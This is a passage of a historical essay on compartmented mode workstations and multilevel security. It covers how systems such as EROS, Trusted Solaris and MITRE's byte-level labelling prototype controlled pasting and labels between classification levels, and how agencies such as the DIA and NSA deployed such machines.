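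Tracing is easy for the keyboard because the window system keeps a list of keystrokes that authorise a copy or a paste, such as Control-V. Mouse clicks are harder because each program draws its own menus, and the window system has no record of where the word "Paste" appears. EROS programs must therefore place a special invisible window over the word. The pointer changes to a shape reserved for pasting when it is over this window, and a click there authorises the paste. The window system ignores the click unless the special pointer has been visible for a minimum time, because a program could otherwise move the invisible window under the pointer just before the user clicked on something else.

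Copying also needs an authorised act. Otherwise, a hostile program could falsely report a copy just before the user pasted, replacing the text the user meant to transfer with its own.

Shapiro and colleagues also tackled a leak that remains after a selection manager hides the identity of the requester. The owner still has to know which format the requester wants. A program at Secret that can choose between eight formats sends three bits down to Confidential with every choice. In EROS, the recipient doesn't send a choice at all:

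1. The window system creates a region of memory for the sender, which writes its data there in its own native format. The sender also supplies a converter, a program that can translate the data into other formats.
2. The window system freezes the region so that neither side can alter it.
3. The recipient gets the data and the converter, and makes its choice of format on its own side. The operating system guarantees that the converter has no way of communicating with the outside.

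A small channel remained because the sender could detect when the recipient released the memory, so a Trojan horse could signal by varying the delay before release. Shapiro and colleagues planned to close the channel by transferring ownership of the memory to the recipient.

The EROS window system is better evidence about tracing user actions than about pasting between classification levels. It had a place for a label check, but the only check Shapiro and colleagues had written approved every request. Their usability test, which they describe as very informal, consisted of a four-year-old using a paint program.

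Later systems took up similar ideas. Genodians (2019), a site for users and developers of the Genode operating system framework, starts from the principle that no program has a legitimate reason to use the clipboard unless the user has just pressed a key or mouse button. Genode's window server can enforce this because it tracks which program has the user's attention. Qubes OS, which runs programs in isolated virtual machines called qubes, has separate keyboard shortcuts for copying between them. Its *How to copy and paste text* gives a sample policy that blocks pasting from any qube into one called "vault" and prompts the user about every other paste.

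### What Sun's users were allowed to paste

The most detailed published rules for a commercial system are those for Trusted Solaris 8 and its replacement, Trusted Extensions, an add-on to ordinary Solaris. Oracle documents both sets, the second in *Rules When Changing the Level of Security for Data*. The rules require the following authorisations, which an administrator must grant.

| Transfer between windows | Trusted Solaris 8 | Trusted Extensions |
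|---|---|---|
| Paste, same label and same owner | None | None |
| Paste to a higher label, same owner | Paste to an upgraded window | `solaris.label.win.upgrade` |
| Paste to a lower label, same owner | Paste to a downgraded window | `solaris.label.win.downgrade` |
| Paste to a higher label, different owner | Paste to an upgraded window, and act as file owner | `solaris.label.win.upgrade` |
| Paste to a lower label, different owner | Paste to a downgraded window, and act as file owner | `solaris.label.win.downgrade` |
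| Drag-and-drop of a selection | Label and owner must match | Label and owner must match |

The owner is the user account under which the program runs. No authorisation allows a user to drag highlighted text to a window with another label, but a user with the right authorisation can drag a whole file from one label to another.

Oracle's rules require an authorisation even for an upgrade, without giving a reason. This is surprising, because moving a Confidential sentence into a Secret window reveals nothing to anyone without clearance, and the Bell-LaPadula rules don't forbid it. The nearest stated reason is in IBM's patent, where Carson and colleagues note that X selections involve communication in both directions, so an upward paste can also leak information downwards. But they only hid the requester's identity and asked the user to confirm, then let anyone upgrade. The leak is therefore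 a good reason to check upgrades, but it doesn't explain why Sun's users needed special permission.

Two other reasons are possible, though neither is the one Sun gave. A malicious Confidential program could put a harmful command in the selection, and the user might paste it into a Secret terminal. Every upgrade also adds to the overclassification that the DIA wanted to reduce.

Suppose an analyst using Trusted Extensions has the downgrade authorisation and copies a sentence from a Secret window into a Confidential one. The selection manager intercepts the transfer and checks the analyst's authorisation. It then compares the two labels and looks up how to treat a downgrade in a configuration file called sel_config. By default, a window called the selection confirmer opens and shows the analyst the sentence. The analyst has 120 seconds to confirm the transfer. Once the analyst confirms, the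 sentence appears in the Confidential window. An analyst without the authorisation cannot make the transfer.

A site could change when the confirmer appeared by editing a configuration file. According to Oracle's *sel_config* manual page, the file had separate settings for upgrades, downgrades and transfers between disjoint labels, where neither label dominates the other. For example, a disjoint transfer from (Secret, {Subs}) to (Top Secret, {Planes}) raises the text's level but still exposes it to people who lack the Subs compartment. Each setting was "n" by default, so the confirmer appeared, and changing it to "y" confirmed every transfer of that kind automatically. Only the security administrator could change the file, and the new settings took effect at the next login.

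The same file could reduce the number of dialogs in a single paste. Before requesting the text, the receiving program may request its length and a list of available formats. Each of these exchanges counts as a transfer between labels, so one paste could open several dialogs. An administrator could set automatic replies to allow the preliminary exchanges, so that the user had to confirm only the transfer of the text.

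Automatic confirmation removed the dialog, but users still needed an authorisation. It also removed much of the protection against Trojan horses. If a site confirmed downgrades automatically, a malicious Confidential program could request the selection whenever an authorised user highlighted something Secret. X alone cannot distinguish that request from a real paste, and without a dialog the user could not stop it.

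Trusted Extensions also had narrower exemptions. Users who had the `solaris.label.win.noview` authorisation as well as the ones for relabelling could change labels without seeing the confirmer. A program with the `win_selection` privilege could move data between windows without going through the selection manager, according to Oracle's *Trusted Extensions Developer's Guide* (2014). A bug in such a program could remove the protection from every window the program could reach.

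### Programs that expected an open clipboard

The DIA wanted analysts to keep their usual programs, so the selection manager was supposed to imitate the normal exchange. Kilpatrick and colleagues had the same goal when they planned to add label checks to X on SELinux, a version of Linux that the NSA had given mandatory access controls. Programs that behaved properly would run unchanged, and a forbidden paste would fail as if the clipboard were empty, because an unexpected error from the X server can crash a program. In IBM's design, the selection manager likewise answered a forbidden request with the standard reply that no data was available.

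But many programs couldn't handle refusals. Walsh's *Application of the Flask Architecture to the X Window System Server* describes the NSA's later work to build SELinux checks into the X server. On the SELinux mailing list, Walsh wrote that the real obstacle lay with application and toolkit developers rather than the server's developers. Applications, and toolkits such as GTK+, which supply ready-made menus and buttons, had to either adopt a newer library for communicating with X, which handled errors properly, or check for errors after every request. Until they did, a correct refusal by the server could crash a harmless program.

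Some programs also used the selection protocol in ways that the older selection managers' designs did not support. In *trusted X and cut&paste*, a March 2007 post to the X developers' mailing list, Toth (2007) described finding this problem in gnome-terminal, a common Linux terminal program. He had spent a couple of months working on a multilevel version of X and had tried to paste between the program's windows at different levels. After talking to other people, he suspected that the problem was much more widespread. He considered it impractical to patch every application, so he wanted X itself to provide a place where security software could intervene.

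Toth had tested only one program, but IBM's patent shows how such failures could arise. The selection manager it describes handled three kinds of request. A simple request transferred everything at once, an incremental request sent a long selection in pieces, and a multiple request put the selection into several properties. The manager allowed multiple requests only between windows at the same label, because the X server did not create false identities for such requests. A program that relied on multiple requests would work normally until the user tried to paste across labels.

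Kilpatrick and colleagues considered letting the window manager handle pasting instead. Whenever the user highlighted new text, a trusted window manager would claim the selection and put it in a window with a special label. The SELinux policy would then control which programs could read from that window. This approach depended on an extension that the developers of XFree86, the version of X then common on Linux, had proposed but not finished.

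X already had a simpler security extension, which grew out of an analysis by the X Consortium (1996). It divided programs into two groups, trusted and untrusted, and protected the first from the second. That is far too coarse for a machine with many labels, and few people used it. When somebody asked the X developers to isolate graphical programs from one another, Stone (2011) replied in *GUI/App level isolation in Xserver/Linux* that the old extension had been neglected but the SELinux extension worked well. He also warned that the proposed isolation would break the clipboard, pop-up menus, virtual keyboards and screen-brightness keys.

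## Labels on paragraphs and bytes instead of whole files

The file that receives a paste on a CMW has one sensitivity label and one information label, however many sources its text came from. Paper documents have finer labels. The current US marking rules, in eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, require every paragraph, title and table of a classified document to start with its own mark, such as (S) for Secret or (U) for Unclassified. The whole document takes the highest of these marks, but a Secret sub-paragraph doesn't make the paragraph above it Secret. Anyone who reuses a paragraph in a new document copies its mark too.

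A CMW had to store a document with paragraphs at different levels in a file whose sensitivity label dominated every paragraph's. A user cleared only for Confidential could not open a file with a higher label, even to read its Confidential paragraphs. To try to fix this, Picciotto and Vukelich modified MITRE's CMW prototype so that every byte of a file could have its own pair of labels (*Fine Grained Labeling, Volume 1*, 1991).

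### What one label per file broke

The DIA required, at a minimum, labels on each file. In November 1991, Picciotto and Vukelich wrote that every CMW evaluated by then met this minimum and did no more.

Giving a whole file one label can cause trouble when programs at different levels share the file. Unix mail programs, for example, add incoming messages to a shared file called a spool. If the spool is labelled Confidential, a mail program running at Secret cannot add a message to it, because that would be writing down. If the spool is Top Secret, the system can let mail programs at every level add messages, but the user can read them only in a Top Secret session. Printer queues and shared configuration files cause similar trouble. Databases with a label on each record, and editors with a mark on each paragraph, also need several labels in one file.

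Vendors worked around part of the problem with multilevel directories. In Trusted Solaris 8, according to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Administration Overview*, such a directory contained a hidden subdirectory for each label, and the system sent each program to the subdirectory that matched its label. In Oracle's example, a Confidential program that lists Zelda's home directory finds the file conf_proj, while a Secret program finds secret_proj1 and secret_proj2. Trusted Solaris also stored mail this way, and Oracle notes that the system notified users separately about the messages at each label.

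Picciotto and Vukelich thought these directories were inelegant. The directories kept files with the same name but different labels from colliding, but a document with Secret and Unclassified paragraphs still had to be one file with one label.

The National Computer Security Center (NCSC)'s *Security Modeling Guide* describes two options that database designers had. Some systems, such as SeaView, split a table with several levels into single-level files. Others kept one operating-system label for the whole file and relied on the database program to label the records.

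Picciotto and Vukelich objected to the second approach, which developers were also using for other kinds of application. An application that decides which parts of a file each user may see needs permission to override the system's access checks. That permission is likely to be among the most powerful privileges on the machine, and commercial software would hold it. Every developer would also have to write trusted code to store the labels and update them after each edit, and that code would probably be long and complicated.

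The results would not work together either, because each application would have its own file format and perhaps a slightly different security policy. Since other programs could still try to open the file, the system would have to protect all of it at the label of its most sensitive contents. The finer labels would therefore be useful only inside the application that created them.

### A daemon between the program and the file

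MITRE's alternative was to do the labelling once, in the operating system. An authorised user chose which files should have fine-grained labels, and the rest kept their ordinary ones. The labels applied to bytes because Unix programs read and write files in bytes. Most of the work fell to a daemon, a program that runs in the background. A read went as follows:

1. A program asked the kernel, the core of the operating system, for some bytes in the usual way.
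2. The kernel checked whether the file had fine-grained labels. If so, it passed the request to the daemon, along with the program's own labels.
3. The daemon collected the bytes that the program was allowed to read and returned them with the join of their information labels.
4. The kernel raised the program's information label accordingly and handed over the bytes.

The daemon ran at system high, with privileges that let it bypass the ordinary checks. Picciotto and Vukelich kept it out of the kernel because a kernel bug can crash the whole machine and a separate program would be easier to move to other vendors' systems.

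The daemon kept a table at the end of the file instead of storing a label beside every byte. Each entry gave the start and end of a stretch of text and pointed to a second table, which listed each distinct combination of labels once. On a 32-bit machine, each stretch took 12 bytes and each combination took 64. A long Secret document with one Unclassified paragraph in the middle has three stretches and two combinations, so its tables would take 164 bytes. But if every byte had a different label from its neighbours, the tables would be far larger than the text.

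The access rules gave programs at different labels different views of the same file. A program could read only the bytes whose sensitivity labels its own label dominated. The daemon skipped the rest without reporting an error and left them out when it counted positions and lengths, so the program had no sign that anything was missing.

Writing was stricter. A program could overwrite only bytes at exactly its own sensitivity label. The daemon skipped any bytes with higher labels, but if one byte in the way had a lower label, the whole write failed and changed nothing. Appended text went after everything else in the file, including the parts the program couldn't see, and took the program's sensitivity label.

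In this example, a 230-byte file contains 100 bytes labelled CONFIDENTIAL [C], then 50 labelled TOP SECRET [TS], then 80 labelled SECRET [S]. Two programs open it, one at Secret and one at Top Secret, and both start with UNCLASSIFIED information labels. Each row of the table starts from the original file.

| Operation | Program at Secret | Program at Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Get the length | 180 bytes | 230 bytes |
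| Read the whole file | First and third stretches, with no gap between them | All three stretches |
| Information label after that read | SECRET | TOP SECRET |
| Seek to position 120 | 20 bytes into the third stretch | 20 bytes into the second stretch |
| Overwrite 10 bytes at position 120 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Overwrite 10 bytes at position 95 | Fails, because five of them are Confidential | Fails, for the same reason |
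| Append 20 bytes | Adds 20 Secret bytes at the end | Adds 20 Top Secret bytes, which the other program cannot see |
| Cut the file to 120 bytes | Deletes the last 60 Secret bytes | Fails, because the part to delete includes Secret bytes |

The Bell-LaPadula rules allow writing up, so they would have let the Secret program overwrite Top Secret bytes. Picciotto and Vukelich forbade this because a program often reads a file, changes a few words and writes it all back. If it were allowed to write up, it might destroy Top Secret text that it could not see. The system could not warn it either, because a warning would reveal that the file contained more highly classified text.

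Writing to an ordinary file could raise its information label but never lower it. With byte-level labels, new bytes took the program's current information label, whatever label the old bytes had. A user could replace a Secret sentence with one written in a newly started editor in the same session, and the label on that part of the file would drop to UNCLASSIFIED. This is safe because the old sentence is gone, as long as the new one isn't based on it.

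The treatment of compartments is less clear. Picciotto and Vukelich's policy hides any byte whose label the program's label does not dominate. But they describe the daemon's read code as skipping a stretch of bytes only if the stretch's label is strictly above the program's. Neither (Secret, {Planes}) nor (Secret, {Subs}) dominates the other, so code that followed this description literally could show Planes text to a Subs program. This may just be loose wording, because they describe the check correctly for file lengths. The write rule doesn't cover such labels at all, which is a notable gap on a machine built to keep compartments apart.

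### What happened to ordinary programs

Existing programs didn't need to be changed or recompiled, because the system calls for reading and writing files stayed the same. The Unix command `ls`, which lists files, reported the length of the part of each file the user could see. `cat` displayed only that part, and the editors `vi` and `emacs` opened only that part.

Any program written to use the labels could open a file in a mode where each read stopped at a change of label and returned the label with the text. Picciotto and Vukelich suggest a version of the word-counting program `wc` that would need no privileges and would report how many lines a document has at each level. An analyst who saw 20 Unclassified lines, 10,000 Secret lines and 200 Top Secret lines might conclude that Secret was the lowest practical level for releasing an edited version.

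Other programs would fail, and mail was one of the cases that had prompted the project. With byte-level labels, mail programs at every level can add messages to one spool, and a user at Secret can read the Secret and Unclassified messages together. But the daemon blocks that user from deleting an Unclassified message, because a Secret program may not alter Unclassified bytes. An unmodified mail program probably cannot recover from that error. An editor running at Secret has the same problem if it saves a document by overwriting all the text it can read, including the Unclassified text.

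Text could also end up in the wrong place. Suppose a Secret comment follows the Unclassified paragraph it discusses. An Unclassified editor deletes all the text it can see, then writes the paragraph back. The comment survives, but the paragraph is now placed after it as new text. Picciotto and Vukelich considered such shifts unavoidable and warned that they could destroy the meaning of a document.

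Finer labels can also remove protection that a whole-file label provides. The NCSC gives the example of a database of troop locations where each person's location is unclassified but the total strength in an area is classified. A Secret label on the whole file keeps Unclassified programs from counting the records. If each record is labeled Unclassified instead, any Unclassified program can read and count them all. An administrator could avoid this by keeping a single label on the whole file, but only after noticing the problem.

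Picciotto and Vukelich had not tried to make their prototype fast. They ran no formal performance tests and gave no timings. From limited experience with it, they reported that reading slowed only slightly and occasional writing was acceptable, but writing a file one byte at a time, with a different label on each byte, was dramatically slower. They expected people to mind the delays less in editors and mail programs, which spend much of their time waiting for the user.

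They did not analyse covert channels either, though they expected many based on timing. For example, opening a file was probably faster if another program already had it open, so one program could signal to another by opening and closing files. The prototype also wrote new text to the disk immediately but kept the new labels in memory until the last program closed the file, so a crash in between could leave text on the disk with labels that didn't match it.

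The project did not explore how trusted applications should use the labels or how to show them to users. Picciotto and Vukelich advised against replacing file-level labels everywhere, though they thought the mechanism was promising in the long term. A further paper on the subject, *Extended labeling policies for enhanced application support* (Picciotto and Graubart, 1994), appeared three years later. No evaluated product appears to have adopted byte-level labels. Trusted Solaris 8, released about a decade after the prototype, still labeled whole files and relied on multilevel directories.

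### Labels on what a program computes

Suppose a Secret file contains paragraphs with the information labels SECRET, CONFIDENTIAL and UNCLASSIFIED. A program running at Secret reads the whole file and writes it back without changing a word. Every paragraph now has the information label SECRET. Picciotto and Vukelich give this example and call the result inevitable with untrusted programs, because such programs cannot keep the labels attached to the text in memory.

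The daemon tracks the label of every byte on the disk, but floating still applies to whole programs, so whatever a program writes gets the join of the labels on everything it has read. Even a sentence copied word for word from the Unclassified paragraph gets a SECRET label.

This caution is reasonable because Unclassified text can still reveal Secret information. A Trojan horse could choose between two Unclassified sentences based on a fact in the Secret paragraph, and anyone who knew the encoding could recover the fact from the choice.

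Fine-grained labels on storage still keep a program from picking up the labels of data it hasn't read. A program that reads one Confidential message from a mixed spool picks up only that message's information label. If the spool had a single label, the program would pick up the join of all the messages' labels. The benefit lasts as long as the program handles one label at a time. A site could check a document's spelling by starting a new copy of the spelling checker for each paragraph, and each corrected paragraph would keep its own information label. The site could not summarize the document this way, because one program would have to read the paragraphs together.

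The prototype let a program with the right privileges stop its information label from rising and supply its own label with each piece of text it wrote. An editor could use this to keep each paragraph's label intact, but those labels would be only as reliable as the editor's code. The operating system would store the labels and enforce access, which would remove much of the duplicated work, but the editor would again need the kind of trust that Picciotto and Vukelich had wanted to reduce.

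A person who writes a report by hand can usually tell which source each paragraph came from and mark it accordingly, but a database system may have no way to work out the actual classification of a query's results. In that case, according to US rules in the eCFR, the results should by default carry the highest classification of anything in the database. Each page must also carry a warning that some of its contents may be less sensitive, and nobody may use the results as a source for classifying another document.

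## What people did with these workstations

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often CMW users pasted text between labels, or a study of how those users worked. Most of the evidence is sales figures, vendors' remarks to reporters, and the recollections of people who built similar systems.

The missing numbers could have come from the machines' own records. In IBM's design, the selection manager stored a copy of every paste between labels. Early versions of Trusted Solaris had audit events for floating information labels, though Oracle lists these among the things that later releases stopped recording. No site released such a log, which is unsurprising because a log containing text pasted from Top Secret windows is itself Top Secret. The lack of figures is therefore not evidence that people seldom pasted.

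Researchers mostly wrote about topics other than how people used compartmented mode workstations (CMWs). The theme of the *16th National Computer Security Conference* (1993) was "User Choices", but none of the titles of its more than thirty refereed papers refers to people using a CMW. The closest are a plan for certifying an Army multilevel system and a case history, partly by Defense Mapping Agency staff, of managing access rights on machines from several vendors.

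### Who bought them

The fullest list of buyers comes from Nextgov's 1996 article, which relied mostly on vendors and contractors. The DIA had stopped backing the CMW by then. The government rarely used the name in new requests for bids, although it still asked for the features in some. Hewlett-Packard, Sun, DEC and the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO) were selling CMWs to the US military. IBM supported its version only in Europe, and Harris, one of the original developers, had dropped out.

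| Buyer | What the machines were for | Number in 1996 | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Message System | Creating encryption keys and signing users' certificates | 57 in use, 50 awaiting installation, 600 on order | 5,000 |
| Air Force airlift command | Command and control | 350 to 400 | Not stated |
| F-22 fighter programme | Maintenance and repair | 100 | 2,500 |
| Navy tactical computer contracts | Several uses, including software for tracking ships | Hundreds | Not stated |

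The biggest order was for certificate stations, which created credentials for holders of the Fortezza encryption card. Such a station needs an operating system that is hard to subvert, but its operator has no obvious reason to paste text from a Top Secret window into a Secret one.

Other buyers used CMWs as servers, which can use labelled network connections and tightly limited privileges without anyone sitting at the machine. Trusted Computer Solutions (TCS), a Virginia company, was building two or three servers to connect networks ranging from compartmented Top Secret down to Secret. It was also developing servers for the Defense Logistics Agency, which had to keep purchases for different classified programmes apart. The Navy expected to move Radiant Mercury, a guard (a system that checks messages passing between networks at different levels), onto Hewlett-Packard's CMW. Two banks had bought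 Virtual Vault, a Hewlett-Packard product built on the same base.

Some buyers did want desktops. The Army had chosen a CMW from TCS as the trusted workstation for its All-Source Analysis System, which handled intelligence. An Air Force air traffic control project was trying out SCO's version because it wanted X programs and Microsoft Office on the same terminal at different security levels. This use is close to what the DIA had in mind in the 1980s, but the article has nothing about what the controllers did with both on the screen.

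Sun put the worldwide market at about $100 million. It charged $995 a copy and said rivals charged up to $2,000 more. Even at $3,000 a copy, $100 million would buy more than 33,000 copies, many times the number of installations Nextgov lists. The estimate probably includes hardware and services, or it is too high.

The only person in the article who mentions pasting is Jess Worthington, a marketing manager at the database company Informix. Worthington complained that CMWs had to save and audit every cut and paste between windows, and that this had made some systems "very slow and bulky". Worthington was a supplier describing a burden on the machine, and gave no timings. If the complaint was fair, slow pastes may have put users off, but this is a guess.

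### Working at several levels

The closest thing to first-hand accounts comes from other multilevel systems of the period. *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) reviews the field since 1965 and prints statements by several of its veterans, including Steve Lipner, who led a DEC project called VAX SVS in the 1980s. VAX SVS gave each level its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, and users moved between them with a few keystrokes. Lipner's team used it in their own development work for about a year and a half, and he recalls that the experience "seemed acceptable". He writes that the big problem arose where users constantly had to downgrade information and confirm that they meant to.

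Lipner gives the example of the Military Message Experiment, an early trial of a multilevel message system. Someone who received a highly classified message and wanted to send a less classified reply had to take extra steps to "declassify" the reply, even if it only confirmed the time of a meeting. Lipner thinks the need to write information down to a lower level is common in real work, and that making it less painful always means trusting more code. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon, for instance, added special powers to its email program for this purpose.

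The National Security Agency ran a multilevel version of Multics, a time-sharing operating system, on a computer called Dockmaster. Tom Van Vleck, who helped write the multilevel features, says the agency made local changes that were probably "illegal". One was a special category that counted as containing all the others. A session in that category could read discussions in every category at or below its level, so its user was in effect working at system high. Neumann calls this "a terrible compromise".

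Van Vleck never used Multics with the multilevel features switched on, and he suggests interviewing people who did, such as staff at Canada's defence department. Leslie Gotch and Shawn Rovansek described in a 1990 conference paper how Dockmaster's users worked with mandatory controls. But Dockmaster was a shared computer without labelled windows, so their paper is indirect evidence about the CMW.

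Two decades later, in *Survey of Collaboration Technologies in Multi-level Security Environments*, a study for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Crabtree and Ianni (2014) searched for research on how people with different clearances work together. They downloaded more than 1,200 articles and judged fewer than 100 relevant enough to read. Few of these mentioned any systematic attempt to find out what users needed. Crabtree and Ianni also wanted to know how people got around security measures to finish their work, but expected to find little because the subject is so sensitive.

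They supplemented the search by interviewing security professionals, including former managers of intelligence operations centres. According to these interviewees, members of a team mostly have the same clearance, so the difficulty arises when one team has to inform another. Usually, somebody with the higher clearance rewrites the report without whatever makes it more sensitive, often just the source and the collection method, and releases the rest at a lower level. Interviewees also described a subtler practice, in which the person who knows more asks questions that prompt the other to look again at the data, without revealing the secret. Some considered this by far the most common interaction between people with different clearances.

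To move files between computers on separate networks, people copied them to a CD and carried it across. Crabtree and Ianni note that this was slow and could cause an accidental breach. They also cite several reports that staff in classified facilities shared accounts because logging in took too long at a change of shift. One interviewee insisted that account sharing would be very rare, and another said that sharing classified information with people who lacked clearances "does not happen. Period." The interviewees were security professionals, and staff would not confess a shortcut to them. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about rule-breaking but better evidence about the approved methods, none of which involves pasting between windows.

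### One screen for eleven networks

The largest reported deployment of a CMW's descendant was at the DIA, a decade after the agency had dropped the CMW. Chen (2006), in *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin*, reported that 10,000 people were using the Department of Defense Intelligence Information Systems (DoDIIS) Trusted Workstation and that 8,000 more would have it by late 2008. This is a press report that relies on the programme's manager, Ryan Durante.

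Each analyst had a thin client, a small terminal that relies on a server for computing. The server ran Trusted Solaris and was physically connected to networks at different levels. As late as 2004, analysts had needed full-sized computers to reach as many as 11 networks. Durante praised the savings on administration, power and cooling, and said the new system would let analysts share information and work more effectively. Chen doesn't mention pasting in the article.

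Wakefield (2005), a security analyst at Sun, says in the slide presentation *Data Interoperability & Data Handling Framework* that a similar system from Sun had 600 seats at the Joint Intelligence Center Pacific, and that analysts had often had up to 10 PCs in a single office. The slides list two separate requirements: a "virtual switch" that gives a single desktop access to several networks while keeping them apart, and a secure way to transfer data between those networks. Sun offered a different product, the Multi-Layer Gateway, for the transfers. The person who wrote a gateway rule could not also put it into force, and the gateway quarantined any data that failed a rule.

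The DIA's programme also had a separate program for transfers, Trusted Relabeler, supplied by TCS. Network Computing's *Reason To Share* says it enforced a Defense Department policy that every document must have two reviews before it moves from one network to another. It sent each document to the authorised reviewers and waited for their approval. An analyst who downgraded text through Sun's selection confirmer would have reviewed it alone. A site that took the policy seriously therefore had good reason to withhold the authorisation for such pastes, although the policy covered documents and may not have covered a single copied sentence.

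Most users also worked in Microsoft Windows. The Trusted Workstation displayed Windows desktops that ran on remote servers, so an analyst could copy between two documents on the same desktop without crossing a label. Only pasting from one network's desktop to another's would have crossed one.

Sun's release notes list a bug in an early 2004 version of Trusted Solaris 8. When a user stretched the desktop across several monitors and pasted between two terminal windows, the window they had copied from closed. Oracle's republished copy of the notes lists no workaround. Sun might have fixed the bug faster if many customers had relied on such pastes, but this is weak evidence, because the bug affected one program in one arrangement of monitors and Sun didn't specify in the notes whether the windows had to have different labels.

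Most people with a Trusted Workstation probably used it to work with several networks on one screen and rarely pasted between levels. The evidence is how the programme divided work between its products, since nobody published logs that would settle the question.

The Trusted Workstation did not make separate computers rare. Jeremy Epstein, who had helped design Trusted X, reported in 2006 that most people who needed several levels still used several machines. He was giving his own judgement rather than survey results, but later reports agree with it. FBI staff were still using a switch that connected one keyboard, monitor and mouse to several computers in turn, according to a GCN (2016) account of a planned replacement there. Everfox's more recent marketing piece, *5 reasons intelligence and defense personnel should change the way they work*, gives the example of a site where 2,000 users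 had needed 8,300 desktops, or about four each. Everfox sells systems that replace such desktops, so it had good reason to choose an extreme case.

### How the information label ended

By the time the DIA's analysts got their thin clients, Sun had removed one of the CMW's two labels. Trusted Solaris 7, which came out at the end of the 1990s, fixed every information label at the lowest value, ADMIN_LOW. Oracle's manual sets out what followed:

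- Information labels no longer floated.
- A program could still ask to set one, but the request had no effect.
- If a file or message arrived from an older system with an information label, Trusted Solaris treated the label as ADMIN_LOW.
- Windows displayed only the sensitivity label, in brackets.
- Printed pages and their cover sheets also carried the sensitivity label.

The last change brought back the lunch note stamped Top Secret, the problem that had led MITRE to add a second label.

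Traces of the old design remained for years. Sun kept the space for information labels in its programming interfaces so that existing software would still work. In Trusted Solaris 8, the tool that checked a site's label definitions rejected any file without a section on information labels, although the system ignored that section. The Oracle release notes advise administrators to copy the section on sensitivity labels and change its heading.

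Neither document gives a reason for the removal, and no Sun engineer appears to have published one. Several explanations are possible, but the evidence for each is circumstantial.

The labels could only rise while a program stayed open, so they may have been too high to be useful. Whether this annoyed people depended on how they worked, such as how often they restarted their editors, and nobody seems to have measured that.

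Sun may also have dropped the information label to reduce upkeep. Floating the label added work to every read and write, and Sun had to maintain special privileges and audit events for it. Sun built Trusted Solaris by modifying the core of ordinary Solaris, so its engineers had to carry every such feature over to each new release. Hewlett-Packard, which worked in a similar way, told Nextgov that adding its security components took six to nine months, and claimed this was faster than its competitors. By 2004 Sun was considering selling the security features as an addition to standard Solaris instead of modifying the core. This makes it plausible that Sun wanted fewer features to maintain, though the plan came several years after the information label was removed.

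Demand for information labels had also fallen. The DIA, the customer that had insisted on them, had abandoned the CMW by 1996. Other buyers were asking for B1 systems, for which the Orange Book required only one label. The standard Sun planned to meet next, the Labeled Security Protection Profile, grew out of the B1 requirements and didn't require information labels either. Many of the machines in the 1996 article were certificate stations, servers and guards. Information labels are most useful to someone who reads several documents and writes a new one, and few of these machines were used that way.

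Compatibility is the weakest explanation. Ordinary programs had no support for information labels, but they didn't need any because the operating system floated the labels for them. Removing the labels created a compatibility problem, so Sun left the storage for them in place.

On the evidence, low demand combined with the cost of upkeep best explains why Sun removed floating labels. If this is right, the removal is weak evidence about whether they worked, because Sun could have dropped a feature that worked well if too few customers would pay for it.

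### Separate systems behind one display

Later designs kept the single screen but separated the programs and files behind it more strictly. Trusted Extensions gave each label its own zone, an isolated environment that shared one operating system kernel with the other zones. Users could still see windows from several zones side by side and, if authorised, paste between them.

The NSA began NetTop in 1999, after an advisory board warned that commercial software was taking over the government's most sensitive systems. Meushaw and Simard, two of its inventors, recount its history in *NetTop Eight Years Later*. NetTop ran several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own copy of Windows and connected to its own network. The virtual machines ran on top of a tightly restricted version of SELinux that users could not access. Meushaw and Simard called this arrangement "Multiple Single Level"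 to distinguish it from multilevel security, because each virtual machine held data at only one level.

A CMW user at Top Secret could open a Secret file directly, while a NetTop user had to work on it in the Secret virtual machine. The plan for the first NetTop product prohibited any movement of data between levels, so an analyst who wanted to quote a Secret document in a Top Secret report would have had to retype the passage or transfer it through another system. The plan also allowed only neighbouring levels, such as Secret and Top Secret, on the same machine.

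After the September 2001 attacks, the US military's Central Command needed access to so many coalition networks that it was running out of room and power for the equipment. The NSA quickly adapted NetTop to give each user up to six networks, two monitors and a desktop that looked like Windows. Meushaw and Simard say that users liked it but support staff didn't, partly because the NSA had not arranged round-the-clock help.

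Their account includes one of the few descriptions of something a user did. When Windows crashed in one of the virtual machines, an experienced operator pressed the reset button, as anyone would on an ordinary PC. Because the designers had put six computers into one box, this restarted every virtual machine and left a mess to clean up.

The NSA took more than 18 months to decide formally what NetTop was safe for, and then approved it only for separating Top Secret from Secret. Several thousand NetTops were in daily use by 2008. The inventors had hoped that a large commercial market would bring down the price, but that market never appeared. They also write that earlier attempts to combine Microsoft programs with secure systems such as Trusted Solaris had all been too slow or too awkward to use. But the DIA was moving thousands of analysts to such a combination, and the project's manager was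 delighted with it. The inventors and the manager were each judging their own project, and neither published measurements.

A third design uses physically isolated computers for the different levels and combines only their video on one display. *The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* (Beaumont, McCarthy and Murray, 2016) describes a hardware device that does this and sends the keyboard and mouse signals to whichever computer the user has chosen. The device needs no trusted software, so there is no large window system for an attacker to subvert. According to the paper, it can also support controlled transfers between levels.

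The only measurement of user behaviour in this history comes from a study of the compositor. *In Search of Perfect Users* (Issa, Murray and Ernst, 2018) reports that 19 of 21 participants behaved securely, even when this took more effort than behaving insecurely. The result is encouraging, but with so few participants, the share of users who behave insecurely could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 30 per cent. People who know they are being studied may also be more careful than an analyst with a deadline.

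### Why multilevel systems stayed rare

*Should the U.S. Navy Adopt a True Multi-Level Security Environment?* (Mannix 2020), a naval officer's thesis, explains how the government now classifies products that connect networks at different levels. Access products let a user see several networks from one place without moving data between them. Transfer products move data and change its label. Multilevel products store data at several levels together and show each user only the data they may see. A CMW let its user both see and move data. The DIA and Sun later bought or sold these functions separately, and agencies can now approve one without the other.

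Mannix concludes from a literature review that multilevel security is possible, practical and secure, but that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are "reticent" to use it. Mannix quotes Ross Anderson, a British security researcher, who wrote in 2018 that most government systems now run at system high, and Crabtree and Ianni, who found that little multilevel research had tried to help teams work together. The thesis therefore adds less independent evidence about adoption than it first seems to, though Mannix also consulted specialists at several military organisations.

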